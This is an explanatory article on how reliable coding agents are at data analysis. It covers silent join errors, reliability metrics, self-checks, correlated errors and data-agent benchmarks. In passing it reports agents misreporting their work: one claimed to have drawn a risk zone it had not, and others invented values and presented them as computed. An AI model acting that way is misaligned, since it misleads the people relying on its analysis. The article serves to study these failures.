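# How reliable are AI agents that analyse data by writing and running code?

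## How a coding agent analyses data and how a wrong number gets through

A data analysis agent is a large language model that answers questions about data by writing and running code. A user gives the agent some files and asks for, say, last year's revenue or the effect of a minimum wage on employment. The agent opens the files, writes a script, runs it, reads the output, and repeats this until it has an answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way, and companies and researchers already use such agents for a good deal of routine analysis. But a script can run without an error and still print a wrong number, and the agent will then report that number as plainly as it would a correct one.

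A language model on its own only produces text. As Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) explain in *Inference After Coding Agents*, it acts by writing text in a fixed format that names an action, such as a command to run. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also gives the model its standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and it enforces any permissions the user has set. A run is one complete attempt, from the question to the final report. The transcript is the full record of the agent's text, its code and everything the code returned.

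The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question about the same files can lead to different scripts. It also keeps no memory between runs unless the harness stores notes and feeds them back. Without those notes, an agent that finds a fault in a customer file on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday.

### One run, step by step

A hypothetical shop has two data files. `orders.csv` holds 1,000 orders of $50 each, so revenue was $50,000. `customers.csv` gives each customer's region. It lists 40 customers twice, because when a customer changes address, the shop adds a new row and keeps the old one. Those 40 customers placed 60 of the orders. The manager asks the agent for last year's revenue, in total and by region.

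The agent starts by listing the folder and printing the first lines of each file. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation explains that the model chooses a command, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output and any error messages. The printed lines show that the amounts are in one file and the regions in the other, with a customer number in both. The agent's next step is to join the files, which means looking up each order's customer number in the customer file and adding the matching region to the order.

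Its first script calls the shared column `cust_id`. No such column exists, Python stops with a `KeyError`, and the harness returns the message. The agent checks the column names and tries again:

```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")[["customer_id", "region"]]

df = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id", how="left")
print(df.head())
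print(df.groupby("region")["amount"].sum())
print("Total revenue:", df["amount"].sum())
```

This time the script runs, and the harness returns:

```
   order_id  customer_id  amount region
0      5001         1217      50  North
1      5002         1084      50  South
2      5003         1391      50   East
3      5004         1150      50  North
4      5005         1322      50   West
region
East     12650
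North    14300
South    13100
West     12950
Name: amount, dtype: int64
Total revenue: 53000
```

The five rows look normal. Each shows a different order with a region. The four regional figures also add up to the total. The agent reports revenue of $53,000, with North the highest region.

The extra $3,000 comes from the join. The pandas library, which the script uses to handle tables, returns one row for every match it finds, so an order from a customer who appears twice becomes two rows, each with the full $50. The other 940 orders match once, so the joined table has 940 + 2 × 60 = 1,060 rows, and 1,060 × $50 = $53,000. *Validating a merge*, a page of teaching material on data science, warns that anyone who expects one row per value in a file that has two will get two after the merge. The regional figures can't be used as a cross-check because the script added them up from the same inflated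 table.

One more line of code would have exposed the error:

```python
print(len(orders), len(df))
```

```
1000 1060
```

Looking up a region cannot create an order, so the two numbers should have been equal.

Human analysts get joins wrong too. When Gunsilius and colleagues reused the data file from another research team's published replication package, they found survey respondents assigned to the wrong country, probably through a faulty merge. They rebuilt the file and repeated the analysis on both versions. The main result was much the same in both, so nobody could have spotted the error from that result alone.

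### What the agent can and cannot see

In the run above, the whole joined table sat in the computer's memory. The agent had five rows of it and five sums. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, describe this situation formally, as a partially observable Markov decision process: a mathematical model of an agent that acts on a system whose full state it cannot observe. When the agent chooses its next step, it has only the history

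h = (u, z₀, a₀, o₀, z₁, a₁, o₁, …),

where u is the question, each z is a piece of the agent's reasoning, each a is code it wrote and each o is the output that came back. The data files are part of the system's state, which does not appear in the list. They reach the agent only through the outputs, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, accordingly define each output as a partial view of the data. Whatever the code did not print, the agent has to assume. Here it assumed one row per customer.

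A preview is weak evidence for such an assumption. If the 60 affected orders are randomly scattered through the file, the first five rows of the joined table show a repeated order only when one of the first four orders is among the 60. The chance that none of those four is affected is about 0.94⁴, or 78 per cent, so even an agent that read the preview carefully would usually see no repeated order.

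The harness further limits what the model sees, because a model can take in only so much text. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, a successful command returns up to roughly 30,000 characters by default. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview of the start and the location of a file with the rest, which it can open. A failed command returns up to about 10,000 characters, with the middle cut out if the output was longer. When a file is too long to read whole, the model receives the first page and a notice that the view is partial. If an agent delegates part of the work to a second agent, it receives that agent's final text but none of the intermediate output.

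These cuts come with a notice or follow a documented rule, but sometimes the returned text is misleading. Anthropic records that before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool answered a malformed search with "No files found" even when the files contained the text. An agent that believed this message would have concluded that the data did not exist.

The agent's own scripts can mislead it in the same way. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that had to map proposed roads and a 5.5 km risk zone around them. Its script finished and printed that it had saved the image successfully, which meant only that the saving step had run. The risk zone was missing from the image, but the agent said it had drawn the zone.

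How much an agent can conclude from an output depends on how much of the data the output covers. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that applies this principle. Suppose the agent filters for rows where the country is "United States". If it has printed every distinct value in the column and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", the filter is certainly wrong. If it has seen only the first few rows, the absence of "United States" from them doesn't show whether the filter is right or wrong.

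### Four ways a run can end

The shop's question could have ended in any of these ways:

| Outcome | What happens in the run | What the manager receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The agent removes the repeated customer rows before joining | $50,000, with the right regional split |
| Non-delivery | The script keeps failing, or the run reaches its time limit | No usable figure |
| Silent error | The join repeats 60 orders and the script runs normally | $53,000 |
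| Fabricated output | The agent cannot open the customer file, so it makes up regions to get the rest of the script working | $50,000, with an invented regional split |

A silent error starts from real data and goes wrong during the analysis. With fabricated output, the agent invents some of the values, or puts them in as placeholders, and then presents them as computed. The manager cannot tell the two apart from the report because both look like ordinary figures, and Yan and colleagues count fabricated data as one category of silent error. To find a silent error in the transcript, a reader has to follow the logic of each step, whereas invented values usually appear in the code as typed-in numbers or a call to a random number generator.

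Whether faulty code produces a wrong answer depends on the question. If the manager had asked for the average order value, the same faulty join would have given $53,000 / 1,060 = $50, which is right. If the manager had asked for the number of orders, it would have given 1,060, which is wrong. An agent can therefore repeat a mistake through a series of correct answers before someone asks a question that the mistake affects.

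Delivering no figure is the safest failure, because the manager knows the figure is missing and can ask again or go to an analyst. A manager who receives the wrong figure of $53,000 puts it in the budget. Silent errors like this made up 405 of the 580 failed runs that Yan and colleagues audited.

During the run, too, a crash is easier to deal with than a wrong number. The agent works from printed output, and an error message tells it that there is a problem. This is how the agent corrected the wrong column name in the first script within one step. Code that runs without an error can also produce output odd enough to alert the agent. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that when a query returns zero rows because of a bad join or filter, the agent investigates and tries again. A total that is 6 per cent too high does not prompt this kind of check.

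For this reason, careful programmers sometimes make code stop with an error when the data breaks an assumption. In the pandas merge command, the optional setting `validate="m:1"` allows many orders per customer but requires each customer to appear only once in the customer table. With that setting, the script above would have stopped with an error at the join, before computing the total.

Crashes are a limited safeguard. Zhou and colleagues point out that an error message often reflects only a late symptom of a problem that began several steps earlier. A script that runs after a repair may also still be wrong. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Agents that received diagnostics after a failure retried 20 of 90 task-runs. All 20 then ran, and 14 gave exactly the right answer. The other six gave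 a wrong answer with no error message.

Software developers have some protection that analysts mostly lack, because software projects usually come with tests that fail when the code is wrong. Anthropic (2026), describing the agent that answers most of its internal business questions, observes that an analytics question often has a single correct answer but no deterministic way to prove it. The company has added several layers of checking, but reports that none of them fully catches plausible wrong answers.

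### Other choices the question leaves open

The manager didn't say how to join the files, so the agent had to decide. Joins can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Yan and colleagues show an agent losing an entire year of data because the join kept only the years present in both tables. In almost any run, an agent makes several other decisions that the request leaves open, often without mentioning them.

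The agent has to pick a source. The shop's folder might hold both `orders.csv` and `orders_final.csv`. At OpenAI there are 70,000 datasets to choose from, and Xu and colleagues quote a co-worker who spends a lot of time working out how similar tables differ, such as whether they include logged-out users. Then the agent has to decide which rows to count, including whether cancelled orders belong in revenue. If the user gives no dates and doesn't answer a follow-up question, OpenAI's agent may assume the last seven or 30 days, which is a reasonable default but gives a different number than the last quarter would.

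Mixed units and missing values can make the numbers in a column wrong. If the shop's payment provider exports amounts in cents, a $50 order appears as 5000. Someone would probably notice a total a hundred times too large, but might not notice if only some of the rows were in cents. In the Eurostat test, the recurring faults in scripts that ran normally included wrong units, wrong filters and tables of the wrong shape. Missing values are worse because files record them in so many ways. If the shop writes −999 for an unknown amount, ten such orders take $9,990 off the total. If the shop leaves the cell blank, pandas skips the order when adding up the column and prints no notice.

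The hardest choice to notice is how to define the quantity. "Revenue" may or may not include tax, shipping and later refunds. Anthropic gives the example of "active users", which requires deciding which actions count as active, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look. Choosing the wrong definition won't cause an error, because every version is a valid calculation.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on company-scale data work, shows how much such a definition can affect results, even with the strongest recent models. One task required agents to decide whether each customer was a member when a notification went out. Twelve runs counted a customer as a member whenever the contract dates covered that moment, up to any termination date. This plausible rule misclassified 8,379 cases. In 5,832 of them, the customer was behind on payment and past the grace period.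 In another 1,757, the notification went out on the day the contract began but before its start time, which the rule missed because the dates included no time of day. In the remaining 790, the notification went out after a cancellation on the same day.

Three runs produced the right table, one each by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at their extra-high effort settings. The same models failed at lower settings. Opus 5.5 worked out the grace period from the data. It sorted orders by the number of days since the customer's last declined payment and found that every order in the first seven days had a member benefit and none did after that. The failed runs had the same tables, and some ran the same check.

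## How reliability is measured and what a passed check proves

An agent may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, even with the same files, so researchers give it the same task several times and count the successes.

### Success over repeated runs

Suppose the shop's manager asks for last year's revenue in n separate runs, and c of them return the right figure. The share c/n estimates p, the chance that a single run on this task succeeds. The three most common measures all start from p:

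- pass@1 = p, the chance that one run succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed

Researchers calculate each measure for each task, then average over the tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. They contrast it with pass@k, which suits programming tasks with good tests, because a programmer can generate k programs and keep one that passes. The shop manager has no such test, so if five runs return five different revenue figures and one is right, the manager doesn't know which.

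Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on the other measures. For example, agent A succeeds 60 per cent of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and 20 per cent of the time on the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 99% | 84% |
| pass^5 | 8% | 50% |

For agent A, pass^5 is 0.6⁵ = 0.078. For agent B, it is the average of 1⁵ and 0.2⁵, which is 0.500. Agent B is easier to work with because a manager can learn which questions it handles. But this advantage holds only when the same question is asked again. If the manager picks five different questions at random, either agent gets all five right about 8 per cent of the time.

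Real agents can behave more like agent B. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 software bugs. For almost every bug, either all five of a model's runs fixed it or none did. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this pattern with an outcome consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Agent A scores 0.04 and agent B scores 0.68. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the overall success rate.

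Two methods of estimating pass^k from a handful of runs give different results. The first raises the success rate to the power k, so three successes in five runs give a pass^2 of (3/5)^2, or 0.36. The second counts the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Five runs form ten possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain two successes, which gives 0.30. Yao and colleagues use the second method, whose formula for c successes in n runs is (c choose k) / (n choose k). *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that the first method overstates pass^k on average. However, the second method returns zero whenever there are fewer than k successes, so *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers a benchmark of business tasks, reports the biased estimate from the first.

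Running the same tasks more times also can't make up for having too few tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and estimated the average success rate. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when the estimate was applied to other tasks of the same kind. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, making the estimate look far more precise than it was.

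### Wrong answers and missing answers

The measures so far treat all failures alike, although a missing figure does the manager much less harm than a wrong one. The silent-error rate among delivered answers leaves the missing figures out:

silent-error rate = silent errors / (all runs − non-deliveries)

Yan and colleagues found 405 silent errors in the work of an existing agent, DS-STAR, which was given 1,054 tasks and failed to deliver an answer on 84 of them. The silent error rate among the 970 delivered answers was therefore 41.8 per cent. Dividing by all 1,054 tasks would give 38.4 per cent, but a manager who has received an answer needs the higher figure. For Yan and colleagues' own system, the rate was 28.1 per cent.

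Grading errors can make these rates inaccurate. According to *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, the first version of the Eurostat test didn't specify how to label the entries in a ranking, or whether to give units as codes or names. The grader accepted only one form of each, so it marked correct figures as wrong. In one condition, this lowered the measured share of exactly right answers by 23.4 percentage points compared with complete instructions.

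An agent can also lower its silent-error rate by abstaining, which means answering that the data at hand cannot settle the question. An agent that abstained on everything hard would have an excellent error rate and be of little use. So researchers report two numbers together:

- coverage = questions answered / questions asked
- error rate = wrong answers / questions answered

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests a harness that withholds counts from the agent when they fail a consistency check. With a 25 per cent fault rate in the data service, the agent answered 67 per cent of questions, and 3.3 per cent of its answers were wrong. Without the harness, 24.6 per cent of answers were wrong.

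Out of 100 questions, the agent with the harness gives about two wrong answers and leaves 33 questions open. Without the harness, it gives about 25 wrong answers if it answers everything. The harness is therefore worth using if a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times as bad as a missing one, as it surely is for a figure that goes into a budget.

### Stated confidence

An agent can also deliver an answer and say how sure it is. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. To measure it, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight the gaps by group size:

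calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose an agent gives 50 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 answers at 60 per cent confidence, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 10 points.

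An agent can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check. If it states 60 per cent confidence every time and is right 60 per cent of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. They also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

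The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks, and some of the newest models discriminated worse than earlier ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to review only the answers that an agent marks as doubtful.

Rabanser and colleagues also combine consistency, the Brier score and robustness to changed conditions into an overall reliability score, and find that this score rose much less than accuracy over the period. They leave safety violations out of the score because an average can hide rare but severe ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, keeps all the measures separate. That seems better for data analysis, because in a combined score, consistent behaviour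 from run to run could offset a high silent-error rate.

### How small error rates compound

The revenue question left the agent several choices. If an analysis depends on m such choices, and each is right with probability q independently of the others, they are all right with probability q^m. If each of ten choices is right 97 per cent of the time, all ten are right about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). For all ten to be right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

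If an agent makes ten choices and gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, multiplying the rates gives a 74 per cent chance that the whole run is right. This is exact if 97 per cent is the success rate of each choice when all the earlier ones were right. If it is just the overall rate for each choice, the answer depends on how the mistakes are spread across runs. If no two mistakes occur in the same run, 30 per cent of runs contain a mistake and 70 per cent are fully right. If the same 3 per cent of runs get every choice wrong, 97 per cent are fully right. Mistakes probably do cluster to some extent, because an agent that misunderstands "revenue" may pick the wrong table, keep the wrong rows and leave refunds in. In that case, 74 per cent is too low.

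A wrong choice can also do no harm, as when the faulty join left the average order value at $50. The agent can also notice the mistake and repair it, but the evidence suggests this is rare. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

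### What a passed check proves

Agents usually run some checks on an answer before they report it, which is called self-verification. How much a pass should reassure the manager depends on three numbers:

- r, the share of answers that are right before the check
- a, the share of right answers that pass
- d, the share of wrong answers that the check catches

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer is right once it has passed:

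P(right | pass) = r × a / [r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − d)]

Suppose a check passes 90 per cent of right answers and rejects 60 per cent of wrong ones, and we run it on 100 answers from a weak agent and 100 from a strong one.

| | 30 of 100 start out right | 80 of 100 start out right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 27 | 72 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 28 | 8 |
| Chance that a passed answer is right | 49% | 90% |
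| Chance that a failed answer is wrong | 93% | 60% |

An answer that passes the check is right about half the time if it comes from the weak agent, but fairly likely to be right if it comes from the other. The weak agent produces so many wrong answers that the 40 per cent the check misses outnumber the right ones. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in practice when it measured the self-checks of ten agents. The check had much the same two rates as here, and a passed answer was right 52 per cent of the time.

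A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a / (1 − d), where a is the share of right answers that pass and d is the share of wrong answers the check catches. Here that is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which moves the weak agent's odds from 30:70 to 27:28, or 49 per cent. Catching more wrong answers would help more here than passing more right ones. Passing every right answer would raise the 49 per cent only to 52, while catching 90 per cent of wrong answers instead of 60 would raise it to 79.

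A second check with the same rates multiplies the odds by 2.25 again and raises the weak agent's figure to 68 per cent, but only if the two checks miss different mistakes, and they often miss the same ones.

### When the check shares the mistake

The 60 per cent catch rate is an average over all kinds of wrong answers, and the rate for a particular mistake can be zero. It is zero when the agent checks the shop's total against the regional figures from the same joined table, so passing that check doesn't make the total any more likely to be right. Redoing the whole calculation in another programming language doesn't help either if the agent still assumes that each customer has one row. It will get $53,000 again, and could then report that two methods agree when both contain the same error.

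The agents in *FeatureArc* wrote and ran their own tests, and most stages ended with those tests passing. A pass was almost no evidence that a stage was correct, since 52.7 per cent of the stages that passed were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages.

Running the whole analysis several times and taking the most common answer runs into the same problem. Suppose each of five runs is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three runs are:

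10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 68%

If each run is right 60 per cent of the time and the runs err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100 per cent as more runs are added. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, dates from 1785. But if five runs all share the same errors, their vote is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single run.

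Voting can lower an agent's success rate. Agent B also averages 60 per cent, but it succeeds every time on half of the tasks and 20 per cent of the time on the other half. On that harder half, a majority of five runs is right only 6 per cent of the time, so voting lowers the average to 53 per cent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority ends up wrong wherever a single voter is right less than half the time.

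This assumes that the wrong runs agree on one wrong answer. If every wrong run produced a different number, two matching right answers would be enough to win the vote. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on school-level maths problems by 17.9 percentage points, and attributes the gain to errors that were largely independent between attempts. Voting works well against errors of that kind but poorly against a misread definition, because every run that misreads it in the same way produces the same figure.

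A common formula puts a number on partly shared errors. If the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, then N runs are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on AI in competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. However many attempts are added, the total never exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

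### Evidence on shared errors

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the finished programs decides each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. In one million random tests, 23 of the 27 programs gave the right output more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

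Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved students from both universities. For example, several students who had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line forgot one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson conclude that voting may deliver less reliability than calculated by assuming independence, not that it is useless.

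Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In the most common fault, many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

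Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 per million across all possible groups of three. But the gain came mainly from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419, because a group of three fails only when at least two of its members fail on the same input.

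Repeated runs of a single model give even less variety. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 fixed 44 per cent of the 50 bugs on average. All five runs failed on 19 of them, although GPT-5 submitted a fix every time. If every bug had been equally hard for it, all five would have failed on only about three. The five wrong fixes for a bug were also far more alike than fixes for different bugs, though some similarity is natural when fixes address the same bug. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and five runs did no better than one.

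Switching to a different model helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Errors coincided more often between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of them.

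Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so models may make the same mistake less often when the answer is a number. Even so, a second check is most useful when it uses different information. For the shop, comparing the result with the bank's record of payments received would be a better check than another five runs on the same two files.

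## Tests with known answers

The shop could check its revenue against its bank records, but for most questions people ask an agent, nobody has the right answer to compare with. To count errors, researchers build benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a set of tasks that its makers have already solved, an answer key with the answer to each task, and a rule for deciding whether an agent's reply matches the key.

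### Building the Data Agent Benchmark

Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) present the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* They first interviewed six companies building data agents to learn what made the work hard. The data for one question was often spread over several databases, with the same item's identifier written differently in each. Some facts appeared only in running text. Some questions needed specialist knowledge, such as the fact that stock volatility must be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

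The companies' own data was confidential, so the team took public datasets, which are usually cleaner, and made them messier. One dataset has a table of books and a table of reviews. The team changed the shared book number so that the same book is `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in the other, and gave the two columns different names. They used a language model to work each book's language, publisher and publication date into a text column, then deleted the original columns. They also put the two tables into different database systems. To find the English-language fiction with a perfect average rating, an agent has to query both systems, extract the language from the text, and match the two forms of the book number.

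Some of the damage is much worse. In a dataset on US government spending, the team replaced about one in ten characters in the contract numbers with similar-looking ones, such as O for 0. They did this separately in each table, so the same contract number can have different errors in different tables. They also wrote the contract amounts in different formats, so one row might have 1.5M and another "one million five hundred thousand dollars".

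The team damaged the data themselves, so they could first compute each answer from the clean data. The test is fair only if the damaged data still determine the answer. As a check, two authors independently solved every query, and the team reworded the ambiguous ones. The finished benchmark has 104 queries on 17 datasets in four database systems, and took about eight months to build. According to the *Data Agent Benchmark* website of UC Berkeley's EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL, an earlier version had 54 queries on 12 datasets, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

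For each query, a short Python script searches the agent's reply for the right answer. The reply has to contain a number within a set tolerance or, if the answer is a list, every item on it. The script ignores everything else in the reply. Suppose the shop's question were in the benchmark, and an agent answered that revenue was $53,000, or $50,000 without the repeated customers. The reply would pass because it contains the right figure, although the manager might well use the wrong one. This makes DAB scores somewhat generous, but Ma and colleagues accepted it because catching the extra wrong statements would require a human or a language model to judge the replies.

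The team ran three agents five times on each query. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness did best, with a pass@1 of 57 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code, 48 per cent. No agent exceeded 70 per cent even when a query counted as solved if any of the five runs got it right. All three scored 93 per cent on the book reviews and zero on a set of patents, where dates were written in too many different ways for the agents' search patterns to match.

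These totals are averages over datasets, which keeps large datasets from dominating but gives single queries in small datasets a lot of weight. On one dataset with two queries, GPT-5.5 scored 50 per cent and Claude zero, which accounts for about three points of the nine-point gap between them.

The agents also had a file of hints describing the damage. Removing it changed pass@1 by at most four points, and two of the three agents did slightly better without it. One agent had the right answer but dropped it after reading a hint about corrupted identifiers that applied to other queries. Knowing about a fault evidently helps an agent little if it can't repair the fault or can't tell whether it affects the question.

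### What other benchmarks test

*KramaBench* puts more weight on finding the right files. Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025) based its 104 questions on published studies and reports in six fields, including astronomy and wildfire prevention. For each question, the agent receives all the files for the field, from five in archaeology to 1,556 in astronomy. It has to find the ones it needs, clean them and compute the result. Nine data practitioners attempted the same tasks and scored 76.75 out of 100. They got everything right in biomedicine but scored 58 in archaeology, so an agent can score below 100 without doing worse than a competent person.

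DABstep has about 450 questions on financial data, which agents must answer by combining the data with written documents. The payments company Adyen built it with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Adyen's *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning (DABstep)*, the best agents got 16 per cent right at launch. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 83 per cent of the easy questions right, but 37 per cent of the hard ones.

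DA-Code is broader, with 500 tasks that Yan and colleagues describe as covering data cleaning and reshaping, exploratory analysis and machine learning. Its solutions are also longer, averaging 85 lines of code compared with 34 for KramaBench, according to *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

In all of these benchmarks, the agent answers one question and stops. Real users ask follow-up questions, change a definition, and later go back to the old one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 68 sessions averaging 33 requests each (2,225 in total), adapted from public data analysis notebooks. In one session about Netflix, the eighteenth request temporarily changes the cutoff for a "long" film. The twenty-fourth is about the current top markets, but the agent must use the scores from before a penalty that was introduced many requests earlier.

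The best of five models in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48 per cent of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a session to the last, partly because a request depends on 2.9 earlier ones on average, so an early mistake can make several later answers wrong. Agents also did much better at setting up an analysis than at restoring an earlier version of it. A stronger harness helped only a little. On a sample of the tasks, Codex scored 4.4 points more than Gemini did in the simpler harness used for the main test.

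*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents whole research studies to carry out. Each of its 20 tasks comes from a published biology paper. The agent receives the raw data (67 gigabytes on average), a research objective and a description of the methods. It must produce 4 to 14 result files, such as a table of which genes are more active in one group of samples. A program compares each file with the published one and passes it if the similarity score is at least 0.80. Biologists helped set this threshold so that a passing file would preserve the main scientific meaning. On average, an attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

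GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 models, reproducing 48 per cent of the files closely enough to be marked correct. On studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, the models averaged only 10 per cent. But the published results may contain errors, and an agent that did the analysis correctly would then lose marks.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

The same wrong answer can earn very different marks. For numbers where an approximate answer is acceptable, KramaBench gives a score of

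1 / (1 + relative error).

If the shop's question fell under this rule, an answer of $53,000 would have a relative error of 0.06, so this silent error would score 0.94. A KramaBench score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the answers were right. DABStep would give the same answer zero, because Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* requires an almost exact match. *OGDA* (2026) explains that a fixed rule grades 94 of the KramaBench tasks and a language model grades the other ten. Lai and colleagues found that this kind of judge agreed with people 84 per cent of the time.

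*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter rule. Each of its 410 tasks requires a complete table, and a single missing or extra row or column makes the answer wrong. The best model, Grok 4.5, scored 66 per cent. In 60 of its failures, it had found the needed result but then added or left out columns. It would have scored up to 81 per cent if the grading had ignored those differences. DAB has the opposite problem, since its grading scripts would pass an answer with any number of extra columns.

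### Scores in 2026

Models have improved quickly, so the date of a score matters. The best system in the March 2026 version of the KramaBench paper used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 56. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reported 82 for Claude Opus 5.5, 81 for GPT-6 Astra and 79 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, all of which beat the human practitioners.

The strongest models also do well on a company's own data. The database company ClickHouse wrote 201 questions for its data warehouse, and *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 77 per cent correctly. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 percentage points lower, but answering all the questions cost $1, compared with $52 for Claude Fable 5.1.

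| Benchmark | Best score | Date | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 82 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | Sourati and colleagues |
| ClickHouse's data warehouse | 77%, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Brown |
| DataSpace | 66%, Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| BixBench3 | 48% of result files, GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Koch and colleagues |
| DAB | 57%, GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | Ma and colleagues |
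| LongDS | 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | Xu, Lu and colleagues |
| DABStep, hard questions | 37%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2026 | Nie and colleagues |

The lower rows mostly come from older models, so the table doesn't rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The newest models would probably score higher on DAB and LongDS. But KramaBench also seems easier for them than some other tests. Sourati and colleagues ran the same models on two other kinds of question. The best score was 72 per cent on consulting questions about messy company tables and 69 per cent on questions that combine a database with web research.

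### Rerunning published analyses

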